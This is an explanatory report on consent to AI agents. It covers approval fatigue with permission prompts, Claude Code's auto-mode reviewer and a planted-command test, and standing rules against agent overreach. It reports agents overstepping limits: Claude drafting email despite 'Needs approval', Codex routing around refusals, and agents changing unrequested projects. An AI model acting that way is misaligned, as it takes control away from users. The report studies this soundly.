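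The neutral banner had buttons to accept all cookies, reject all cookies or open the settings. Of the people who saw it, 65% accepted on the assigned sites and 61% in their own browsing. The other designs changed the answers by very different amounts.

| Change to the neutral banner | Assigned sites | Own browsing |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" hidden behind the settings menu | Rejections down 17.8 points, from 24% | Rejections down 9.4 points, from 14% |
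| "Accept all" hidden behind the settings menu | Acceptances down 46 points | Acceptances down 43 points |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | Acceptances up 2.0 points (could be chance) | Acceptances up 3.8 points |
| "Accept all" at the top, other buttons greyed out | Acceptances up 3.5 points | Acceptances up 3.1 points |

Hiding the reject button cut rejections by about three quarters on the assigned sites and two thirds in ordinary browsing. Colour and order had little effect. Similarly, making an expensive option merely look preselected had no effect in the British mock shop. In both cases, people changed their answer when the one they wanted took more work to choose.

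When the researchers hid the reject option, only some of the people who would have rejected accepted instead. Acceptances rose by 8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 5 in ordinary browsing, while the others closed the banner or picked individual categories in the settings menu. When the researchers hid "accept all" instead, the share of people who closed the banner in ordinary browsing rose by 30 points.

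Closing the banner didn't clearly show whether a person wanted to accept or reject cookies. On the neutral banner, 8% did so on the assigned sites and 22% in their own browsing. In a final survey, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, 21.7% believed that it meant accepting them, and the others were unsure or didn't answer. American websites usually treat it as acceptance. Farronato and colleagues reclassified each closed banner according to what the person thought it meant, and estimated that about 30% of people intended to reject cookies. Only 14% had pressed the reject button on the neutral banner in their own browsing.

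People were 7 points more likely to accept on sites they normally visited, on top of a 3-point increase for sites they had heard of. But differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between sites. The researchers deliberately left out persuasive wording because their sample was too small to test all the ways of phrasing a request, so their finding that obstruction matters more than appearance doesn't extend to wording.

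### One choice for every site

People took 7.34 seconds on average to deal with a neutral banner in ordinary browsing. They visited about 53 different sites a week, so they would spend about six and a half minutes a week on banners if every site had one. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth about $4.

People who saw banners more often did not make significantly different choices. During the week of ordinary browsing, the extension showed half of the participants a banner at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every hour. But both groups became quicker to dismiss banners as the days went by, and in the researchers' model, closing the banner had become more attractive than pressing "reject" by the third day. Both rates were also fairly slow compared with those of an agent that asked before every step, which could easily interrupt its user many times in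 10 minutes.

Farronato and colleagues then estimated what different rules would be worth to users. They inferred how much people value accepting or rejecting cookies from their answers to the neutral banner, and how much they dislike opening the settings menu from their answers to banners with a hidden button. Opening the menu took about 4 extra seconds, and the researchers used each person's reported income to value that time, which let them express all the estimates in dollars. They made these estimates for the whole sample and for the 18% of users who strongly dislike sharing data.

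| Rule | Average user, dollars a week | Users who dislike sharing |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" hidden, closing means accepting (common in the US) | 2.03 | −2.63 |
| All buttons visible, closing means rejecting (the European norm) | 2.58 | 0.91 |
| All buttons visible, closing means accepting | 2.65 | −0.12 |
| The same, and everyone knows what closing means | 2.89 | 0.60 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 5.03 |

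Only the differences between rows are meaningful, because the model does not set a zero point. Showing every button is worth about 60 cents a week to the average user. Making a single choice in the browser is worth roughly another $3.70, even compared with the best banner and users who understand it. Nearly all of that gain comes from saved time. For banners to do as well, people would have to deal with each one in 0.64 seconds.

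When a user closes a consent banner without choosing, treating that as acceptance is 7 cents a week better for the average user than treating it as rejection, but about a dollar worse for each user who dislikes sharing data.

These estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that everyone would answer the browser's request, that its designers would not manipulate it, and that one person's choice has no effect on anyone else. The model also assumes that people avoid the settings menu only because of the time it takes. If the menu also confuses them, the calculation undervalues what they care about relative to their time. The paper also reports people's beliefs inconsistently. Where it sets out the model, it swaps the two shares, with 52% expecting a closed banner to mean acceptance. If the calculation used those shares, the estimated gain from correcting people's beliefs is unreliable,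 though the much larger gain from a single choice should still hold.

According to a summary of the May 2026 version by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026), browser-level controls bring 150% more benefit than banning manipulative designs. If that figure compares gains, the advantage has shrunk considerably, since the 2025 figures imply that the controls bring more than seven times the gain of a ban. It may instead compare totals, in which case little has changed, since the 2025 total for the controls ($6.63) was already about two and a half times the total for a ban ($2.65).

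Participants' stated preferences agree with the model: 62.4% wanted one control for all sites and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site. By contrast, of the 54 patients who answered at the English fracture clinic, 36 wanted the clinic to ask for consent at every use of the AI or at every visit, 6 wanted it to ask once for all future visits, and 12 wanted no AI at all. About half of the patients rarely used health services, so being asked each time would be little trouble for them. Someone who visits 53 websites a week would save much more effort by answering once.

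### From cookie banners to AI agents

Some of these findings should apply to AI delegation. A set-up screen for an email assistant that offers only "Turn on" and "More options" has the same layout as the cookie banner that removed most of the rejections. Regulators in Europe and several American states already act against such designs. People will also close the screen without choosing, and if they respond as they do to cookie banners, about half of those who close it will think they have refused.

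If a user closes an AI agent's consent screen, that should count as a refusal. In the cookie model, counting it as acceptance was better by a few cents, because most users were happy to share data and a wrong guess did them little harm. A wrong guess does more harm when the tool can send messages in the user's name.

The case for asking only once carries over less well to AI agents. A cookie banner can list what the user is agreeing to, and the settings menu in the experiment had six categories. An agent's future actions are not on any list when the user consents. Permission to "send email on your behalf" covers both confirming a plumber's visit and offering the landlord a higher rent. Recording tools do only one thing, but even then patients can't know at the start of a visit everything they will want to say. One Toronto doctor described a patient who agreed to the recording and later asked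 to have it turned off, and said that such requests usually come from people in vulnerable, stressful situations.

A single browser setting works for cookies partly because a person's answer varies so little from site to site. With AI, the answer depends more on the task. Of the 103 New York patients, 65 were comfortable with the tool writing routine notes, 44 with AI helping to reason about treatment plans, and 31 with AI helping with diagnosis. At least 34 were therefore comfortable with the notes but not the diagnosis, and a single question about "AI in your visit" would have recorded the wrong answer for them on one of those tasks.

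The balance between time and mistakes also changes. At the wage the researchers used, a 7-second request costs the user about 7 cents. If there is a 1% chance that the user would have refused an agent's action, and the mistake would cost $50, acting without asking has an expected cost of 50 cents. Asking is worth the interruption in that case, but not when the agent is only filing a newsletter. This assumes that the user reads the request properly and would catch the mistake.

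## What happens when people must approve an AI agent's actions one by one?

Asking before each action helps only if the user reads the request and can recognise a bad one. Most of the evidence comes from AI coding agents, whose users can face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. These users approve nearly all of them, and when researchers planted dangerous requests among the ordinary ones, people approved most of those too.

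### What a permission prompt asks of the user

A permission prompt pauses an agent just before it acts, until the user answers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode for Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. In this mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or in some cases choose "don't ask again".

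Each approval is a small opt-in. A user approving an email before Claude sends it can read the whole message, but a software developer approving an agent's command usually sees much less of what it will do. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code that file contains.

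*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files. Weak user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to choose "always allow".

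Someone who answers a hundred prompts and sees nothing go wrong comes to expect that the next one will be fine too, and becomes less attentive. This is usually called approval fatigue. Users are also delegating so they can spend their time on something else, which makes the problem worse. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

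### Browser warnings and phone permissions

Long before AI agents, people had to respond to browser warnings about unsafe sites and to phone requests to let an app use the camera or read their contacts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on both. Studies of browser warnings, such as *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), found that a warning's appearance affects how people respond. Other work on security messages found that people pay less attention to them the more often they see them. Research on Android phones found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.

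These findings probably carry over to AI agents, though not exactly. Phone permission prompts cover a short list of things, and a camera prompt means the same thing every time. A coding agent chooses its commands as it works, so the user has to work out what each one does and whether it fits the task. Repetition also doesn't always change people's answers. In the cookie banner experiment, people who saw banners more often made much the same choices, although everyone became quicker to dismiss them.

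### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude describes how it intends to do a whole task and asks for approval.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code in a terminal had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. That is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so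 either about 48% or about 24% of active users had a nearly unlimited exception. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if the agent seldom made harmful requests. If 20 of an agent's 10,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused only those 20 would still approve 99.8%.

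| Reviewer | Requests rejected | Harmful requests caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Makes no mistakes, and also turns down 280 harmless requests that don't suit the task | 300 | 20 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 300 | 0.6 on average | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every harmful request and the other usually catches none. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful.

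The comparison with plans has the same weakness. People may reject more plans because more plans should be rejected, or because rejecting a plan is how a user asks for changes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned an agent about to run a risky or destructive command. So developers may disagree with an agent's direction much more often than with any one step.

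Staying alert is also hard when harmful requests are rare. In the invented example, one request in 500 is harmful. If reading a prompt takes about 7 seconds, as dealing with a cookie banner did, a user spends nearly an hour reading for each harmful request, and the other 499 answers make no difference.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic ran a better test, in which the researchers knew which request was dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

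Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic compared this with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's automated check missed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

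Testers who saw a planted dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because even the early group let through about five commands in six. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or not understood the command. The drop also compares different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic does not say how the study chose when each tester saw it. If fast clickers got through more prompts, the late group would contain more of them.

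At these catch rates, asking for approval saves much less. In the example of the $50 mistake, asking was worthwhile because the user always caught the mistake, so 7 cents of their time avoided an expected loss of 50 cents. A user who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves 6.8 cents, about what the interruption costs. A user who catches 5% saves 2.5 cents, well under that cost.

The real figure for developers is probably higher than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so they had less reason to read closely. It's hard to say how much this matters without repeating the test on people's own work, which would be difficult to do ethically. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the automated alternative.

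A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic did not report false alarms for the planted test, but in March it had tried an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If the rate is still about that low, auto mode isn't catching dangerous commands by blocking actions indiscriminately.

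Auto mode did less well in March on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Treating "looks good" as permission to send an email is the same mistake. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

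Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and an AI model graded the harm.

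### What developers weigh when they answer

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all of the 107 (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of access, and 82.2% were more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment, where mistakes can't spread. Two thirds were less willing to approve a request that did not match the task.

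In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the machine. Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo an action. When an agent asked to delete something, one developer would ask it why, and preferred to delete it manually.

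These criteria are sensible, but people can apply them only to requests they read. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher because respondents were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

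Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Reviewing the code also doesn't make up for careless approval, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

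Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still hear about more problems and have more prompts to get through, so the survey can't establish the cause. Its respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media.

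Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to wave through four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. They may just be more careful people. Another explanation, suggested by Wu and colleagues, is that a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check. If so, a better prompt would show what an action will do. For an email agent, it would show the full text and every recipient instead of only "Allow Claude to send?"

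### Why repeated approval is poor evidence of preference

Suppose an email user approves 50 replies in a row. An assistant that learns from its user's decisions might treat this as permission to send replies without asking. That would be a mistake if the user stopped reading after the first ten, but the record of clicks would be the same as if the user had read and liked all 50.

Several researchers are building tools that predict permissions from past decisions, so Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval alone as a sign of a lasting preference. Their interviewees clicked through prompts out of habit or because a deadline was close. The automated check that Anthropic tested in March had a similar fault, in that some of its misses came from treating approval of one action as permission for another like it.

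A refusal can be just as unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route. Users often want an agent to find a workaround, since it may be able to finish the job without, say, a file it can't read. But this developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the reason for the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people distinguish between "don't do this" and "don't attempt anything that needs this".

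### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by changing the default. It introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an early version for some company accounts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that all users could choose it from 10 July. Until August, auto mode was opt-in and manual approval was the default.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). For the time being, it stayed opt-in for large companies on the Enterprise plan and customers who reached Claude through cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. By early December, Anthropic had also dropped the plan restriction for people using an up-to-date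 Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

In August, what Claude Code told users depended on their settings. People who had never chosen a mode saw a notice the first time a session started in auto mode. The notice appeared once at the top of the session in a terminal, and in VS Code it stayed on screen until they dismissed it. People who had set a different mode kept it, and Claude Code asked them once whether they wanted to change. Nothing changed for people whose company administrator had fixed the mode.

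The first group could opt out, while the second group was actually asked. People who liked manual approval had no reason to write it into their settings, because it had been the default, so Claude Code could not tell them apart from people who had never thought about it. Someone who had deliberately kept manual approval for a year would have received the notice and not the question.

A developer who knows how can easily switch from auto mode back to manual approval. Pressing Shift+Tab changes the mode for the current session, and a line in a settings file makes manual approval the default for every session. Administrators can lock the mode for everyone or remove auto mode. Asking Claude in the chat to switch back doesn't work.

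For people who stay with manual approval, newer versions of Claude Code add the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to many shell command prompts. This is convenient for anyone tired of prompts, but people see the offer while they are clicking through approvals, so the switch, like the clicking, may be a result of fatigue.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that automated review is better than asking people to click every few steps, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Willison worried more about hidden instructions that outsiders plant in material the agent reads. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic had made 720 such attacks on Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Willison preferred to keep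 agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, objected to how the change reached people. Vonk had switched auto mode on in June, knowing what it did and accepting the risk, but remarked that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic could reply that the old default applied to those people too, and that manual approval would have protected them less. If the planted test is even roughly right, most of them are safer now. The people who are worse off are those who really did read every request. A notice doesn't help users find out whether they belong to that group, and many who think they do are probably wrong.

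Some organisations had also relied on the prompts. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on running AI agents, warned teams that if their safeguard was "the developer approves each action", they had lost it on the day of the change. Such teams could restore it by locking the mode for everyone. But when a developer clicks through hundreds of prompts a day, the logged approvals are poor evidence that anyone checked the actions.

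## Can people set an AI agent's permissions in advance?

People can tell an AI agent in advance what it may do, but many who get the chance choose to be asked again later. In an experiment on everyday tasks, people who wrote their own rules answered fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but they also let through more actions that nobody had requested. Plans, checkpoints, predictions and automated review also reduce the number of prompts, and the user has to judge something different with each.

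### Five alternatives to approving every action

| Arrangement | What the user decides | Example with an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | Whether a whole class of actions may go ahead, needs a question first, or must never happen | "Ask me before sending. Never delete." |
| Plan approval | Whether the steps the agent proposes are right, before it takes any of them | The user approves "find the lease, check the repairs clause, write to the landlord" |
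| Checkpoints | Whether the work so far is right, at a few points during the task | The assistant pauses once it has found the clause |
| Predicted permissions | Earlier cases, from which software infers the answer to new ones | The user has often given tradespeople the home address, so the assistant gives it to a new plumber |
| Automated review | Whether a second AI system should judge each action | The second system lets a reply go out and stops a mass deletion |

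Users can write a standing rule in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In *AC4A*, a research system for controlling what agents can access, a user can type "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". The system turns the sentence into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect (*AC4A*, 2026). Withdrawing a permission is less straightforward because permissions can overlap. Deleting one may leave the agent with the same access through another, and the user has to notice this.

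Many developers already set limits in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of respondents said they did so, for example by blocking certain folders or commands, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. But permissions don't specify what the user wants done, so an agent can stay within them and still go beyond the request, which researchers call overreach. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too.

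### A simulated day with standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background could prevent an AI assistant's overreach by writing rules. The 113 participants, all in the United States, supervised the assistant through one scripted day of emails, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or announcing the trip publicly.

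One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, based on judgments an AI model had made beforehand. The review let eight actions go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Unlike the automated check in Claude Code, it blocked nothing itself, so only participants could stop overreach in this group.

Before the day began, the third group set four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each rule, participants had to choose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first, or could never take the action. No option was preselected. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

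| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Cases of overreach (7 each) | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Cases blocked | 142 | 166 | 97 |
| Share blocked | 59.7% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person, including any set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead under every arrangement.

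The rules did not reliably save time either. Yan's totals imply that each person who set rules spent about 31 seconds setting them and 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything. On the first day, setting the rules took up most of the time they saved. On a second day, the same rules might save about 44 seconds if people kept answering in the same way.

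### Why the rules blocked less

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they still had 13 of the 18 decisions to make.

Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, the "ask" rules prompted people about 199, and they approved 133. The "allow" rules let 15 through automatically, and the "never" rules blocked the other 31. People had therefore personally approved 90% of the 148 cases that went ahead.

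If this group had refused the prompts as often as the people asked to approve every action, they would have stopped about 119 of the 199. Adding the 31 that the "never" rules blocked gives 150 of 245, or 61%, slightly more than that other group stopped. The rules themselves therefore reduced protection only a little, and the loss came from how people answered the prompts.

Haste does not seem to explain those answers either. People with standing rules took about 9 seconds over each prompt, a second longer than people who approved everything. The rule writers may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Under automated review, participants knew that the assistant asked only when it was unsure, so a prompt was a mild warning. A prompt triggered by the user's own "ask" rule does not suggest that the assistant is unsure.

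People had some reason to avoid firmer rules, because the categories were coarse. Choosing "never" for all four would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also six of the 11 necessary actions. A spending limit would not have helped, because the ride the user wanted cost more than either of the two unrequested purchases. Some narrower rules would have worked. Allowing private messages to named people but forbidding public posts, for example, would have let the dinner reply through and stopped the travel announcement.

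Coarse categories can't be the whole explanation, though. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Yan points out that participants could not know this when they set the rule. But even people with a settled view often didn't set a rule to match it. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category. In 22 cases, a person in the rules group answered "never" both times or "do it automatically" both times, but in only 11 of these did the person set the matching rule.

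When an "ask" rule led the assistant to request approval for an action that the person had earlier said it should never take, the person approved it in 24 of 56 cases. People may have had good reason to reconsider once they saw the details, or the ease of approving with one click may have weakened an objection they had thought through.

Yan concludes that "ask" is not the cautious middle option it appears to be, and suggests showing people how many prompts a rule would produce before they choose it. For actions the user can undo, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would be an opt-out for each action, with the usual weakness that a user who isn't looking counts as agreeing.

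### What the experiment cannot separate

Yan compared three complete arrangements that differed in who made the decisions, when, how broadly and after how many prompts, so the experiment can't show whether writing the rules caused the extra approvals. The approval rates at the prompts are also hard to compare. People who said "never" to a category saw no prompts about it, so a more permissive group answered the prompts that remained. This explains part of the gap between 67% approval with standing rules and 40% with approval of every action. It doesn't affect the 20-point difference in blocking, which counts every case, including those the rules blocked automatically.

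Not all participants were randomly assigned to their groups, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among participants recruited before this, the gaps were larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

It is also debatable how much of the approved overreach was a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, whatever the participant thought of it. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would probably call helpful. But people with standing rules had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions, including the public post (48%, against 21% of those asked each time) and reading private messages (74% against 35%). Participants were supervising an imaginary person's day for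 $10, and might have guarded their own messages more closely.

### Plans and checkpoints

Approving a plan puts the main decision at the start, when changing course is easy, and Claude Code users turn down plans far more often than individual permission prompts. But it is hard to decide how much a plan should contain. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study of a daily assistant that plans before acting, describes a trade-off in which readers need detail to spot flaws but too much of it tires them. A plan to "write to the landlord about the repairs" is easy to approve, but it leaves out what the letter will concede.

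Checkpoints let the user review the agent's work while it is under way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked seeing only the finished result, but they did not want to check everything either. One said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself". When a result was wrong, most of them looked back through the steps for the first mistake, corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

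Zhou and colleagues built a model that estimates how long each of these stages takes and places checks to minimise the total expected time. In their shopping task, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so the chance of a faultless run was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Each step took 20 seconds. If the first step goes wrong and the user finds out at the end, the agent has to redo all eight, which takes 160 seconds. A check after the fourth step would halve that. But if only the eighth step goes wrong, the earlier check takes time without saving any.

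They then compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end, in a simulation with 48 participants. Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Tasks were about 29% faster with checkpoints when the error came early and 2% faster when it came in the middle, but 4.5% slower when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred checkpoints and seven preferred the single check.

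Zhou and colleagues did not test whether checkpoints are better than approving every step. Their participants also had unusually good reason to pay attention, since six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error. In the model, a more accurate agent needs fewer checks, but its users would also see few errors, which is what makes people careless with permission prompts.

The model also included only time, but users care about other things too. One participant wanted more checks for trip planning but none before the end of a grocery task, although the agents often failed at shopping. Checkpoints also help only with mistakes that the agent can redo. A check can't undo an email the agent has already sent, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

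### Predicting the user's answer

If people will not write firm rules, software might infer the rules from their choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read requests, such as retrieving last year's tax details, and chose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no for each piece of data the assistant wanted. The researchers then built a system that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people.

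The prediction system got 85.1% of decisions right. A system that shared everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were "always share". Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the prediction system scored 66.9%, below that baseline, although it refused some requests, which the baseline never would. With the person's decisions on one to four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

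The system made errors in both directions. It would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where people refused (roughly 350 of 2,319). When Wu and colleagues kept only the system's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of decisions, so the user would have to make the rest.

Accuracy was also lowest for some of the data that people care most about. The system was right every time about fitness goals but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Most of its mistakes on payment details were refusals to share something the user would have shared, which interrupt the user but don't leak data.

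The test left out every answer that applied only once, so the 85.1% describes only the cases in which people were willing to commit to a lasting answer. On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of the data and "never" for 11%, which means more than half of their answers were one-off decisions. Yan found the same reluctance to commit.

An accurate prediction of a user's choice may also repeat the user's mistake. In some scenarios the assistant requested data that the task did not need. When participants wrongly believed that the task needed it, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that learns from such choices will learn to overshare on the user's behalf. People also approve requests out of fatigue, so a system could show the user the rule it has inferred and ask for confirmation before applying it, as Yan proposes.

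### What products offered in mid-2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined the permission settings of five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They connected test accounts, tried each setting, gave the agents tasks and then tried to withdraw their access. Most of the agents either asked permission for nearly everything or left the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control.

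| Agent | What users could set | What they could not see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes decided for itself that it needn't ask |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to a folder, on request | No way within the app to withdraw the access from an old session |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Yes or no to each action | No way to approve in advance |
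| ChatGPT agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | Took actions, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in the ordinary chat |
| Codex (coding) | Automated review on or off; off by default | No way to turn it on for some tools and not others |

The problem with Claude's chat setting is the most relevant to consent. Claude created an email draft without asking, although that action was set to "Needs approval". When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, and a user who asks for an email presumably wants a draft. But the user had chosen to be asked, and no setting guaranteed that Claude would ask. The user could only block the action altogether.

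The wording of Claude Cowork's prompt was also misleading, because it told users that permission to delete files would end when they began a new task. New sessions did start without that permission, but it still applied if a user reopened the old session.

These products change quickly, so some of these gaps may have closed since, and Michael and Roesner could see only how the products behaved. Research systems were not clearly ahead. Of the 21 proposals they reviewed, six let users write permissions in plain language, but five gave users no way to state permissions and instead predicted them from the request or the situation. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Most of the commercial agents did better on this.

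Users are unlikely to notice such gaps from how much control they feel they have. Yan's participants rated their control as high under all three arrangements. Those who wrote rules stopped the least overreach, but their ratings did not differ reliably from the others'.

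## Does saying that AI was used lower trust?

A manager who sends a letter that ChatGPT drafted can mention this or keep quiet. In most experiments, people who disclose that they used AI are trusted somewhat less, which researchers call a disclosure penalty. The loss of trust is usually modest and varies a good deal with the kind of work. It is larger if someone else reveals that they used AI.

### Thirteen experiments on owning up

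*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Participants judged supervisors, professors, job applicants, designers and investment funds, some of which disclosed that they had used AI. Trust was lower after disclosure in every experiment.

The drops in trust were fairly similar across three groups. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

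Students trusted the professor who used AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant, as Glessmer (2025) points out in reading notes on the paper, so they don't seem to have been reacting to delegation in general. People also trusted a person who disclosed using AI less than an AI that did the same task by itself. General suspicion of algorithms doesn't explain the whole penalty, since it should apply at least as strongly to the AI alone.

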